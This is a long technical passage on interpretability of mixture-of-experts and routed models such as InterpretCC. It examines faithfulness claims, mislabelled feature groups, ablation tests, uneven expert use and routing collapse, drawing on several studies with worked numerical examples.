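Swamy and colleagues list a "ground truth faithfulness" score in a comparison on artificial data. It is "always 100" for both InterpretCC designs, NAM and both versions of SENN, and "≤ 100" for three after-the-fact methods, including SHAP. These bounds follow from how the researchers classify each method, so no experiment could have given InterpretCC a lower score. The student model with two constant subnetworks would also get 100.

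The entries for SENN show how much the classification matters. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that SENN lacks faithfulness because it can't explain anything outside its concepts.

In the same comparison, the researchers did measure three scores. One is the share of an explanation's five top-ranked features that actually determine the labels in the artificial data. Feature gating scored 88 percent, group routing and NAM 76 percent, and SHAP 52 percent, with standard deviations of 15 to 23 points. This suggests that InterpretCC finds useful features about as well as the other methods. But the score doesn't measure faithfulness, because if a model relies on irrelevant features, a faithful explanation has to list them and will score badly.

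The design does guarantee that inactive subnetworks add nothing to the output and that active ones receive only their own features. It would therefore be accurate to tell a teacher, "The regularity and video subnetworks produced this prediction, and the model selected them using all 45 measures."

### Is it enough to know which groups the model used?

Swamy and colleagues deliberately left the reasons for the router's choice out of the explanations because they don't think users can act on them directly. That is reasonable if the active subnetworks account for most of the prediction. But for the student with a quiz average of 40 percent, the reason for the selection is the only thing worth acting on. Users would need to know how much the prediction depends on the router's choice before they could safely ignore the reasons for it.

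A readable router, such as the decision trees proposed in Swamy's thesis or the linear router in the fully readable version of IME, would expose the leak, though it wouldn't prevent it. The teacher would see the rule "if the quiz average is below 50 percent, use effort" and could judge the explanation accordingly. Reading the router's rule is much harder in a language model, where even a linear router works on hidden states that nobody can read directly. The descriptions that Lasy and colleagues generate for experts in gpt-oss-20b only partly predict the router's choices.

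Designers could also reduce the leak by training each subnetwork on all the students before adding a router. The effort subnetwork would then have to learn how effort relates to the outcome, and its output would be constant only if effort did not help predict the outcome. Jethani and colleagues propose something similar, a predictor that learns to work with any subset of the features, not only those the selector picks. Some of the leak would probably remain, because the router could still predict the outcome from the features and choose whichever subnetwork gives that answer.

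### When the group names are wrong

An explanation can also mislead when the route is right but its labels are wrong. This seems to happen in the InterpretCC model for breast cancer, whose three subnetworks are named after cell nuclei.

The dataset's documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the 30 measurements differently. The dataset's creators measured ten properties, such as radius and texture, of each of the many nuclei in an image. They then recorded three summaries of each property for the whole image, which were the mean, the standard error and the "worst" value (the average of the three largest). The 30 measurements therefore form three natural groups of ten, one for each summary.

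If the researchers split the columns in their usual order, the subnetwork labeled as the third nucleus receives the largest values from across the image. A doctor who read "nucleus 3" might look for one abnormal cell, when the model had used those values instead. The mislabeling doesn't affect the model's accuracy, and the grouping could be quite useful with the right labels. But no one could have detected the mislabeling from the accuracy figures or a faithfulness score.

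### What the route leaves out in language models

In a mixture-of-experts language model, much of the computation happens outside the experts. Lasy and colleagues explain that the experts replace only the feed-forward part of a Transformer layer, which processes each token separately. The attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, runs for every token whichever experts the router picks, so a list of the chosen experts doesn't show which earlier words influenced a prediction.

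Some models also have shared experts that run for every token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V2-Lite as choosing six of 64 experts in a layer and always running two more. A record of its router's choices therefore omits a quarter of the experts that process a token. Two texts could have identical routes and still lead to different next words.

### Removing, blocking and forcing a subnetwork

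Researchers can test whether a subnetwork matters to a prediction by changing the model and checking whether the prediction changes. The result depends on what they change, as the used-car model with two active subnetworks shows.

| Change | Subnetworks that contribute | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 8.4 |
| Set the output of subnetwork 2 to zero | 1 | 7.3 |
| Block subnetwork 2, so the next-best one runs | 1 and 3 | 11.3 |
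| Force subnetwork 4 to run instead of 2 | 1 and 4 | 11.9 |

Removing subnetwork 2's output lowers the estimate, but blocking the subnetwork raises it. Blocking measures the difference between a subnetwork's contribution and that of its replacement. If the two contributions are similar, the effect will be small even when the blocked subnetwork contributes a lot.

None of these tests would detect the leak through the router. Suppose an engineer blocked the effort subnetwork for the student with the low quiz average, the regularity subnetwork took over, and the prediction flipped from "fail" to "pass". The flip would show that the effort subnetwork's output matters, but it could be mistaken for confirmation that effort itself mattered. Only changing the student's features can show which of them the prediction depends on.

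Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, tried several such changes on language models with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Their experts are unusually simple. Each one computes a single number from the token's hidden state, scales a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the hidden state. The researchers labeled an expert by finding the words that its list makes more likely. They judged about 15 percent to be clear specialists, such as one for "before", "after" and "prior".

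Removing a single expert could have a large effect. When the researchers set one expert's weights to zero, the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" fell from 15.6 to 3.9 percent.

They also blocked one expert from each of four categories and measured how the probability of words in that category changed.

| Category of the blocked expert | Change in probability |
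|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Linking words such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the last two experts rarely ran on the test prompts. Blocking an expert that isn't running can't show what it does when it runs. The same problem weakens their comparison with randomly chosen experts, whose removal had no effect. Only about one percent of a layer's experts run for any token, so a random one would almost never have been active. Blocking another active expert would have been a fairer comparison.

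The researchers' router represents tokens and experts as points in the same space and picks the experts that lie in nearly the same direction as the token. To force an expert to run, they moved the token's point toward it. Doing this with the time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, by a median of 321 percent. Some of the prompts, such as "The recipe calls for", had nothing to do with time, and a small probability can still be small after such an increase. For six other categories, the increase ranged from 3 to 71 percent.

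Forcing a route shows that it can produce an effect, but doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Moving the point toward one expert also changes the scores of all the other experts in the layer, so the effect comes from the new route as a whole. When the researchers steered toward a time expert and a place expert in the same layer, the increase for time words shrank from 567 to 41 percent. Steering toward experts in different layers caused much less interference.

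In the most convincing test, the researchers left the router unchanged and replaced the output list of a place expert. The probability of place words fell by 45.8 percent on relevant prompts and didn't change on unrelated ones. This is good evidence that the label correctly describes what this expert contributes. It is less clear whether the result would hold for experts with millions of parameters, which can do many different things.

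### Would another route have given the same answer?

Yoon and colleagues asked what would have happened if the router had chosen differently. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they replaced the eight chosen experts in one layer with other sets of eight, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favoring those with higher scores. They tried 32 alternative sets and recorded the probability of the actual next token under each.

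They then sorted the tokens by their average probability under the alternatives. "Confident" tokens averaged above 90 percent, "ambiguous" ones between 50 and 90 percent, and "fragile" ones 50 percent or less. The table shows the results for the last layer, in percent.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Probability under the router's choice | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
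| Probability under the best route tried | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| Router's choice was the best of all 33 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

For nearly four fifths of the tokens, a different choice among these experts would have led to nearly the same prediction. The route correctly records which experts ran, but it would be misleading to say that the model predicted the next word because of those particular experts.

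The choice mattered much more for fragile tokens, where the best alternative raised the probability by about 20 points. But the router's choice was the best of the 33 less often than the 3 percent expected by chance. It was among the best ten 36.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 30 percent expected by chance, so it seems to have been a middling choice. So when the route makes a difference, a reader can't assume that the router picked the experts best suited to the token.

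The 20-point gap probably overstates the problem, because the best of 32 alternatives will often beat even a reasonable choice. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a low-probability token in a correct solution may have been a lucky draw. The pattern was similar in three other models, although OLMoE's router did better than chance on fragile tokens, making the best choice 6.4 percent of the time.

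The researchers trace the problem to training. Suppose the used car in the earlier example really sold for 12. The model estimated 8.4 with subnetworks 1 and 2, and training adjusts their gate weights to reduce the error. Subnetworks 1 and 3 would have given 11.3, but training never runs that combination, so the router gets no signal that it would have been better. Load balancing may make subnetwork 3 run more often, but it doesn't compare the two estimates either.

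To test whether a router could learn to choose better routes, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, which contains less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. Success on competition problems rose slightly in both models. In Qwen3, the new router chose the best route for confident tokens only 27.0 percent of the time, down from 42.7 percent, yet the average probability of the correct next token stayed at about 99.5 percent. However, all these comparisons changed one layer at a time, and changing the route through all 48 layers could have a much larger effect.

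## How uneven is subnetwork use, and what does that do to explanations?

A reader can learn little from one input's route without knowing how the model routes other inputs. If the used-car model runs subnetwork 1 for every car, a buyer who sees subnetwork 1 in the explanation for one car learns nothing about that car. Researchers have found models of very different sizes in which a few subnetworks process most inputs and the others rarely run.

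### How often a subnetwork runs and how much it counts

Activation frequency is the share of inputs for which a subnetwork runs. It says nothing about the subnetwork's gate weight when it does run.

Suppose the used-car model prices 100 cars and runs two of its four subnetworks for each. For 90 cars, the router gives subnetwork 1 a weight of 0.6 and subnetwork 2 a weight of 0.4. For the other 10, it gives subnetwork 1 a weight of 0.2 and subnetwork 3 a weight of 0.8.

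| Subnetwork | Activation frequency | Average weight when it runs | Share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.56 | 56% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.40 | 36% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.80 | 8% |
| 4 | 0% | – | 0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an expert's importance as the sum of its gate weights over a batch of images. By that measure, subnetwork 3 has little importance, but for the ten cars that use it, it has four times the weight of the only other active subnetwork.

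### Three measures of unevenness

Suppose a model's four subnetworks have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The simplest measure of unevenness is the largest share, 0.7. It doesn't show how the remaining 0.3 is split among the other subnetworks.

The squared coefficient of variation uses all the shares, dividing their variance by the square of their mean. The mean here is 0.25, so the squared deviations are 0.2025 for the large share and 0.0225 for each small one. They average 0.0675, and dividing by 0.25² gives 1.08. Perfectly even use gives 0. The maximum is one less than the number of subnetworks, so values are hard to compare between a model with four subnetworks and one with 64.

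The effective number of subnetworks is easier to interpret. It starts from the entropy of the shares pᵢ:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The large share adds 0.25 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.23, for a total of 0.94. Raising e to this power gives about 2.6. The model's use of its subnetworks is therefore about as concentrated as if it divided the work evenly among 2.6 of them.

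| Shares | Largest share | Squared coefficient of variation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 2.6 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.8 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.0 |

All three measures describe totals, so they can't show whether routes differ from one input to the next. A model that sends each car to one of four subnetworks, with a quarter of the cars going to each, gets a perfect score, and so does a model that runs all four on every car with a weight of 0.25 each. A reader can learn something about a particular car only from the first model's routes.

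### Which groups InterpretCC used

In InterpretCC's news model, the ten Dewey subnetworks had similar average weights, between 0.10 and 0.21, but the router activated some of them much more often than others. The language subnetwork, for example, had 18,335 activations. Swamy and colleagues conclude that most articles pass through the same few subnetworks and that the others matter only for particular articles.

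The paper doesn't state which articles the count covers. The language subnetwork's 18,335 activations can't all come from the 3,000 test articles if each article counts once. The subnetwork ran for 51 percent of articles if the count covers the 36,000 training articles, or 47 percent if it covers both sets.

Each subnetwork's average weight presumably covers only the articles for which it ran. If the ten weights sum to 1 for every article, their averages over all articles would also sum to 1, so they couldn't range from 0.10 to 0.21.

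The language subnetwork also seems to collect words unrelated to any Dewey topic, so one of the names readers see most often may be the least meaningful.

For film reviews, the router again relied on a few subnetworks, but this time the weights were also uneven. Only three of the ten had an average weight above 0.15.

The breast cancer model is closer to the used-car example. According to the earlier version of the paper by Swamy and colleagues, the router used the first two subnetworks much more often than the third. But the average weights were 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, so the third counted most when it ran. (The paper prints the last figure as "0.0.70", presumably a misprint.) A doctor who looked only at frequency might dismiss the subnetwork that dominates the prediction for the patients it is used for. This subnetwork's label, the third cell nucleus, is probably wrong.

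On the signal processing course, Swamy and colleagues compared usage under all three groupings of the students' data:

- With GPT-4's groups, the router relied most on the competency group, which has five measures. "Interaction patterns" came second, although it has 22.
- With groups based on source papers, one paper's measures dominated both the activations and the weights.
- With groups based on learning behavior, frequency and weight diverged. Effort, proactivity, consistency and control each had an average weight above 50 percent when they ran, however often that was.

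Subnetwork use in the same course can look more or less concentrated depending on how someone defined the groups. A large group doesn't necessarily get more use.

The counts are again unclear. The researchers write that the model used the dominant subnetwork for over 17,500 students, but the course had 4,012 students, and the four courses in their main comparison had 12,545 in total. The count must include some students more than once or cover other data. The comparison between groups may still hold, but nobody can convert the counts into activation frequencies.

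Measures from two of the source papers were used most often in all but two of the six courses, and the models predicted poorly on those two. The researchers take this as confirmation that the most-used measures matter. It could also mean that the router learned little on those two courses, regardless of how useful the measures were.

### A standing committee in language models

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of imbalance in three mixture-of-experts language models. (This is a different study from *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, whose first author is also called Wang.) It used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and sorted it into nine domains such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law.

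For every question, they recorded the weights that each layer's router gave to all the experts at the last token. They averaged these weights within each domain and ranked the experts. An expert became a candidate if it ranked in the top k in at least eight of the nine domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs per token. They kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with a stable rank. They call the result a standing committee, and it had one to five members in every layer.

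The table shows how similar the domains were and how much weight the committees received. Overlap is the same measure as in the comparison of mathematics solutions, applied to the top k experts of two domains.

| | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 64 | 64, plus 2 shared | 128 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Average overlap between domains | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
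| Lowest overlap | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Committee's share of the weight, by layer | 15–44% | 20–71% | 14–67% |
| Layers in which the committee has over half | 0 of 16 | 10 of 26 | 5 of 48 |

The strongest result is the average overlap of 0.87 between domains' top eight experts. Two domains that share seven of the eight have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so an average of 0.87 means that most pairs differ by at most one expert. Two random sets of eight from 64 would have an overlap of only about 0.07. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts meant to handle common knowledge and leave the others free to specialize, but a small group of its routed experts is still used heavily across domains.

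The Gini coefficients are less striking than they look. They range from 0, when all experts have equal shares, to nearly 1, when a single expert has everything. A layer that always ran the same eight of 64 experts with equal weights would have a coefficient of 0.875, compared with OLMoE's 0.90. The equivalent layer for Qwen3 would have a coefficient of 0.94, compared with the model's 0.95. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger, but most of the difference between these models follows from the share of experts they run.

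According to the abstract, the committee also "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but the study's layer-by-layer results show a majority in only 15 of 90 layers. An expert that always ran alongside seven others, all with equal weights, would receive 12.5 percent of the routing mass, so three such experts would receive 37.5 percent. OLMoE's largest committees, which have three members, receive 44 percent, only moderately more.

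Experts that are used equally widely can also differ in weight. In one DeepSeek layer, two further experts were used as widely as the committee members, ranking in the top six for all nine domains. They didn't qualify for the committee, and had only about 60 percent of its members' average weight.

Looking only at the last token may exaggerate the similarity between domains. Engineers usually give language models exam questions in a fixed format, often ending with a cue such as "Answer:". If these questions all ended the same way, the routers were processing the same token each time, while the model was doing the same task. The experts chosen for subject-specific words such as "enzyme" and "plaintiff" might overlap much less.

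The researchers repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, which they sorted into four language groups. The committees were again small, with one to four members, and had between 12 and 66 percent of the weight in the 14 layers the researchers report. This is good evidence that the imbalance doesn't depend on the exam format.

The members were mostly different, though. Only eight of the 28 members of these 14 committees also belong to the exam committee for the same layer. Chance alone would produce about one match, so the model does reuse some experts. But a committee that is stable across subjects such as law and chemistry can still change with the kind of text.

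Committee membership also depends on how many experts run. When the researchers set OLMoE to run six experts instead of eight, 39 percent of the original members remained on the committees. With four experts, 17 percent remained, and with 12 or 16, under 30 percent did.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by suppressing the members' weights in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaling the other weights. The table shows the results on the exam questions, in percent.

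| Layer with a suppressed committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 58 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 10 | 9 | 55 | 36 |
| 26 | 3 | 59 | 38 |

The damage is severe, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare it with the damage from suppressing random or equally active experts. Suppressing any experts with large weights might do as much harm. The committee's share of the weight also doesn't predict the damage. In layer 10, the committee is a single expert with 24 percent of the weight, and suppressing it did more harm than suppressing three experts with 52 percent in layer 2.

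With the layer 26 committee suppressed, only about 5 percent of the model's answers were correct, while guessing among four options would give 25 percent. Suppressing the committee therefore seems to have disrupted how the model answers, not just removed some of its knowledge. This would fit the researchers' view that committees handle grammar and the framing of questions, which they base on a small case study of words such as "which", "suppose" and "the".

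### How much a name in the route tells a reader

Seeing a subnetwork in a route is informative only if the reader couldn't have predicted it. Information theory measures this in bits. If a subnetwork runs for a share p of all inputs, learning that it ran for this one provides

−log₂ p bits

A person learns one bit from the result of a fair coin toss. The table shows how many bits a reader learns when a subnetwork appears in a route, when it doesn't, and on average.

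| Activation frequency | Bits when it appears | Bits when it is absent | Average bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Suppose a student model uses the regularity group for 95 percent of students. In a class of 30, a teacher would find regularity in 28 or 29 of the explanations and would soon learn little from seeing it. Its absence from the other one or two would be more informative. But the explanations list only the groups the model used, so the teacher would have to notice that regularity was missing.

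A teacher learns much more from seeing a group that the model uses for only 1 percent of students, because it places the student in a small and unusual set. Averaged over all students, though, the teacher learns even less from this group than from the common one, because it rarely appears. A subnetwork that runs for about half of the inputs distinguishes them best.

Bits don't measure importance, and the regularity group might account for most of every prediction. If so, leaving it out because it is common would make the explanation unfaithful. A designer could keep it and print its frequency next to the name, such as "regularity (used for 95 percent of students)". The teacher would then know what the model used and whether that was unusual.

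Bits don't measure the quality of a label either. InterpretCC's language subnetwork may run for about half of the news articles, which is close to ideal by this measure, but a reader still learns little if the subnetwork mostly collects leftover words.

The experts in a standing committee have the same problem as the regularity group. Because they rank near the top in every subject, their presence in a route can't distinguish a law question from a chemistry question. The experts outside the committee are the informative part of the route, but they have the least weight.

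### What heavy use does to an expert

A subnetwork that runs more often also gets more training. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and colleagues studied how this affects image networks under attack. An attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a defense that includes such altered images in the training data.

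The researchers replaced parts of ResNet networks with experts and trained them on CIFAR-100, as in the study that found experts for flowers and marine animals. They compared training penalties meant to keep expert use even. When they used the switch loss in a model with eight experts, the router still sent most test images to very few of them, with or without adversarial training. The entropy loss kept several experts active.

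They then turned off the router and sent every image to the same expert. In the models trained with the entropy loss, no single expert matched the complete model, as one would expect if each had learned only part of the task. In the models trained normally with the switch loss, at least one expert did as well alone as the complete model. Such a model is in effect an ordinary network, and its routes explain nothing if they send every image to the same expert.

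Five models with different numbers of experts underwent adversarial training with the switch loss. In three of them, some experts resisted attacks better alone than the complete model did. The best of these experts classified about 25 percent of the attacked images correctly, up to 7.5 percentage points more than an ordinary ResNet-18.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts may have become robust because the router concentrated the training on them, but they don't compare each expert's robustness with how often the router used it. Another possibility is that an attacker can alter an image so that the router sends it to the wrong expert, which can't happen when the expert is fixed.

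Overuse didn't make the models as a whole more robust. In nearly all configurations, models trained with the entropy loss resisted attacks better than those trained with the switch loss. The router also often failed to use the most robust experts. This matters more to someone reading a route, because it means the router's choice of an expert isn't evidence that the expert is the most reliable one for the image.

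### Too few cases to check

The accuracy of a rarely used subnetwork is hard to estimate because it runs for few test cases. Suppose a test set contains 1,500 cases and a subnetwork runs for 1 percent of them, or 15. If 12 of those 15 predictions are correct, its measured accuracy is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 55 to 93 percent, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For a subnetwork that runs for 95 percent of the cases, the same measured accuracy would have an interval of 78 to 82 percent.

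Measuring a rarely used subnetwork's accuracy to within about five percentage points requires roughly 250 of the cases it handles. If it handles 1 percent of all cases, the test set needs to contain about 25,000.

A problem in a rarely used subnetwork is hard to detect from the model's overall accuracy. If the model is right in 90 percent of the other cases, its overall accuracy is 89.7 percent with a rare subnetwork that is right 55 percent of the time, and 90.0 percent with one that is right 93 percent of the time. That difference is much smaller than the usual spread between two training runs of InterpretCC.

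Many real test sets are far smaller than 1,500. The breast cancer test set has about 57 patients. Swamy and colleagues don't say in the text exactly how often each subnetwork runs. The third subnetwork has an average weight of 0.70, but if it ran for one patient in ten, it would have only about six test cases. Even if all six predictions were correct, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 61 percent.

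Rarely used subnetworks also have few cases to train on. About 3,200 students from the signal processing course were available for training, so a subnetwork that the model used for 1 percent of them would have had about 32 students of its own. InterpretCC's soft masks let every subnetwork learn a little from all the other students, but a student has little influence on a subnetwork when its gate weight for that student is tiny.

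### When a person's case is rare

When a student's prediction depends on a group that the model almost never uses, the test results can't rule out an accuracy of only 55 percent, which is hardly better than a coin toss for a pass-or-fail prediction. The explanation probably still looks better than most, because it names something specific to this student instead of the reason everyone else gets. It may also be perfectly faithful about what the model used.

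Rare cases may also be harder than average, like the images left for the later experts in Ghosh and colleagues' models. If the students who share a rare route have something else in common, such as working night shifts, the model's mistakes could mostly affect them. Overall accuracy and the explanations that most teachers see would barely change.

A designer can at least show how much evidence there is, for example by adding to the explanation that the model has used this group for only 15 test students and was right about 12 of them. A teacher who reads that has a good reason to talk to the student before acting on the prediction. The accuracy interval of 55 to 93 percent also assumes that the new student resembles the previous 15, which is harder to judge with so few.

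## Why does routing concentrate on a few subnetworks?

Usage counts don't show why some subnetworks run more than others. If a model sends 90 percent of used cars to one subnetwork, the other subnetworks may never have received enough training examples to learn from, or those cars may be alike. An engineer should retrain the model only in the first case.

Routing can concentrate on a few subnetworks for at least four reasons, and several can apply at once. Training can reinforce a subnetwork's early lead, some kinds of input can be much more common than others, and some work may be necessary for every input. In models like InterpretCC, the way the designer grouped the features can also favor certain subnetworks.

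### Feedback during training

At the start of training, all the subnetworks are about equally bad, but by chance one does slightly better on the first few examples. The router gives that subnetwork more weight, so training adjusts it more than the others. It then improves faster, and the router raises its weight again.

*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, 2013) described this loop in a network with two layers of experts. With ordinary training, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the rest, even though the routing was soft.

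To stop this imbalance, Eigen and colleagues kept a running total of each expert's gate weights. When an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin, they set its weight to zero for the current example and rescaled the other weights. Later they removed this limit and trained the model further. On images of handwritten digits shifted by up to four pixels, the experts in the first layer specialized by position and those in the second by digit. All the experts had become useful, so the imbalance without the limit probably came from how training began and not from the data.

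Shazeer and colleagues called the imbalance "self-reinforcing" and measured its effects. They trained a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran for each token, with and without penalties on uneven use. They set up the router so that the experts started with roughly equal loads. Without the penalties, the busiest expert ended up with 17.8 times the average load, running for about 28 percent of tokens, compared with an average of 1.6 percent. The coefficient of variation of the experts' total gate weights was 3.04, the same as if 25 experts had split the weight equally and the other 231 had received none.

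The unbalanced model had a perplexity of 39.8, compared with 35.6 or 35.7 for the versions with penalties. In a separate comparison, a balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7. The unbalanced model therefore predicted text about as well as a balanced model with less than half as many experts, which is strong evidence that its concentration was a failure.

### A collapse in one dimension

In *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019), Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues call it module collapse when a router picks only one or two modules, whatever the input. They illustrate it with points that each lie near one of two straight lines. Each module in the model is also a straight line, so the router should send each group of points to its own module.

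An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Half of the points lie near the line y = x and half near y = 3x, and the router can distinguish the two groups. Each of the three modules multiplies x by its own slope. The table shows each module's squared error at x = 1, where the correct answer is 1 for the first group and 3 for the second.

| Module | Starting slope | Error on y = x | Error on y = 3x |
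|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −2 | 9 | 25 |
| Green | 1.8 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Yellow | 7 | 36 | 16 |

Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Green has the smallest error on both lines, so the router sends it nearly all the points.
2. Training moves green to a slope of 2, the best compromise between the lines. Its error is now 1 on each.
3. Red and yellow learn only when the router tries them at random, so their errors stay large and the router keeps choosing green.

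One module with a slope of 1 and another with a slope of 3 would leave almost no error. But red doesn't predict the first line better than green until its slope rises above 0, and yellow doesn't predict the second better than green until its slope falls below 4. Until then, every point the router sends to red or yellow makes the predictions worse.

Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that the router chooses correctly at each moment, because green is the best module available, but the router's estimates don't account for what the other modules could learn. They add that the estimates can be out of date. If a module has improved by training on one kind of input, the router may still rate it by its old performance on another kind, and so never try it on that other input.

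They also describe the opposite failure, in which the router is so flexible that it gives small sets of training examples their own routes. The model then fits the noise in those examples and does badly on new ones. A rarely used subnetwork can therefore be a sign that the model has overfit, or that the router favored other subnetworks early in training.

Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee a good model either. In tests on CIFAR-100 images, most of the training methods that Rosenbaum and colleagues tried either collapsed or learned little when the router received only the images. Two methods kept using a variety of modules, but their models still performed about 30 percent below those whose routers also received a label for the general category.

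### Collapsed models fit worse

The term module collapse comes from *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018). *Modular Networks* reports that collapsed models reach a lower likelihood than models that use their modules, meaning they give less probability to the correct answers. Collapse therefore happens because training fails to find a better solution that exists, not because the data need only one module.

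Their remedy separates the choice of modules from the training of modules:

1. Assign every training example to randomly chosen modules.
2. For a batch of examples, draw a few alternative choices from the router. Switch an example to an alternative if it gives a higher combined probability of the choice and the correct answer.
3. Keep the assignments fixed while training the modules and the router for many steps.
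4. Repeat the last two steps.

Kirsch and colleagues say that the many training steps between reassignments are essential to avoid collapse. The random start probably helps too. In the example with two lines, red would train on about a third of the points before the router could stop sending it points. All three modules would move toward a slope of 2, and small differences between them could then grow into a proper division of the points.

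On a small language modeling task, a model trained this way that picked one of 15 modules had a perplexity of 230, compared with 247 for a single fixed module. Picking three of 15 gave a perplexity of 246, no better than the 241 for three fixed modules. On CIFAR-10 images, the modules improved accuracy on the training data but not on new images, because the router overfit.

Kirsch and colleagues also use two entropies that together distinguish collapse from confident routing. One is the entropy of the router's weights for a single input, averaged over all inputs. The other is the entropy of the weights after they are averaged over all inputs. The table shows both for three routers with four subnetworks.

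| What the router does | Average entropy for one input | Entropy of average use |
|---|---|---|
| Sends each quarter of the inputs to a different subnetwork | 0 | 1.39 |
| Sends every input to the same subnetwork | 0 | 0 |
| Gives all four subnetworks equal weight every time | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The entropy for one input measures how widely routing spreads that input across subnetworks, which measures of total use don't capture. A low entropy of average use doesn't prove that training failed, because it would also be low if nearly all the inputs were of one kind.

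### When a balanced router becomes unstable

*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) shows how strong the feedback must be to destroy a balanced division in a simplified router with two identical experts. Each expert has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Using an expert raises its score, and both scores slowly decay toward zero.

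If z is the gap between the two scores, the simplest version of the model is

dz/dt = −z + a tanh(z/2)

The left side is the speed at which the gap changes. On the right, −z is the decay, which pulls the gap back to zero. The function tanh(z/2) equals the difference between the two experts' shares of the work, and a is the strength of the feedback.

For a small gap, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, so the equation becomes

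dz/dt ≈ (a/2 − 1) z

If a is below 2, the gap shrinks and the router returns to an even split. If a is above 2, any small gap grows until the decay stops it. Solving for where the two terms cancel gives the final splits.

| Feedback strength a | Final split |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 |
| 2 | 50 to 50 |
| 2.2 | 75 to 25 |
| 3 | 93 to 7 |
| 4 | 98 to 2 |

The experts are identical, so a 98-to-2 split doesn't mean that the one with the larger share is better. Chance determines which expert gets that share. In Kiselev's general version, the threshold is 2γT instead of 2, where γ is the decay rate and T is the softmax temperature. A higher temperature makes the routing probabilities less extreme, so it takes stronger feedback to push the split away from even.

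The imbalance is also hard to undo. Suppose a is 4, expert 1 has 98 percent of the work, and a constant push h toward expert 2 enters the equation, perhaps because the data have changed. Expert 1 still has 90 percent when h is 1 and about 85 percent just before h reaches 1.07, but beyond that point its share falls to less than 1 percent. Expert 2 then keeps 98 percent even if h returns to zero. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, an imbalance can remain after an engineer removes whatever started it.

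Kiselev also trained a small model to recognize handwritten digits using two experts, each too limited to do the task well alone. Pushing the router toward one expert made their use more uneven and lowered accuracy, and a balancing penalty reduced both effects. Kiselev notes that with larger experts, one could solve the task by itself and collapse would hardly affect accuracy. A user then couldn't tell from the accuracy figures that the routes had stopped distinguishing between inputs.

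The equation explains how a lead can sustain itself, but it can't predict whether a particular model will collapse. Kiselev doesn't estimate *a* for a large model. The scores in the equation also don't depend on the input, so it describes a general preference for one expert rather than a router that sends different inputs to different experts.

### Why an unused expert recovers slowly

Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studied what happens after an expert has lost most of its weight. An expert with a weight of 0.01 recovers slowly, even if it would now improve the predictions. Its output hardly affects the prediction, so training barely changes its score. Because the weights come from a softmax, a change in the score also hardly changes a weight this low. Both effects are roughly proportional to the weight, so the speed of recovery is roughly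 proportional to the weight squared.

For two experts, the equation is

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)² × Δ

where p is the weight of the neglected expert and Δ is its advantage over the other one. With Δ fixed at 1, this gives the following times, in arbitrary units.

| Starting weight | Time to reach a weight of 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 1% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 494 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 |

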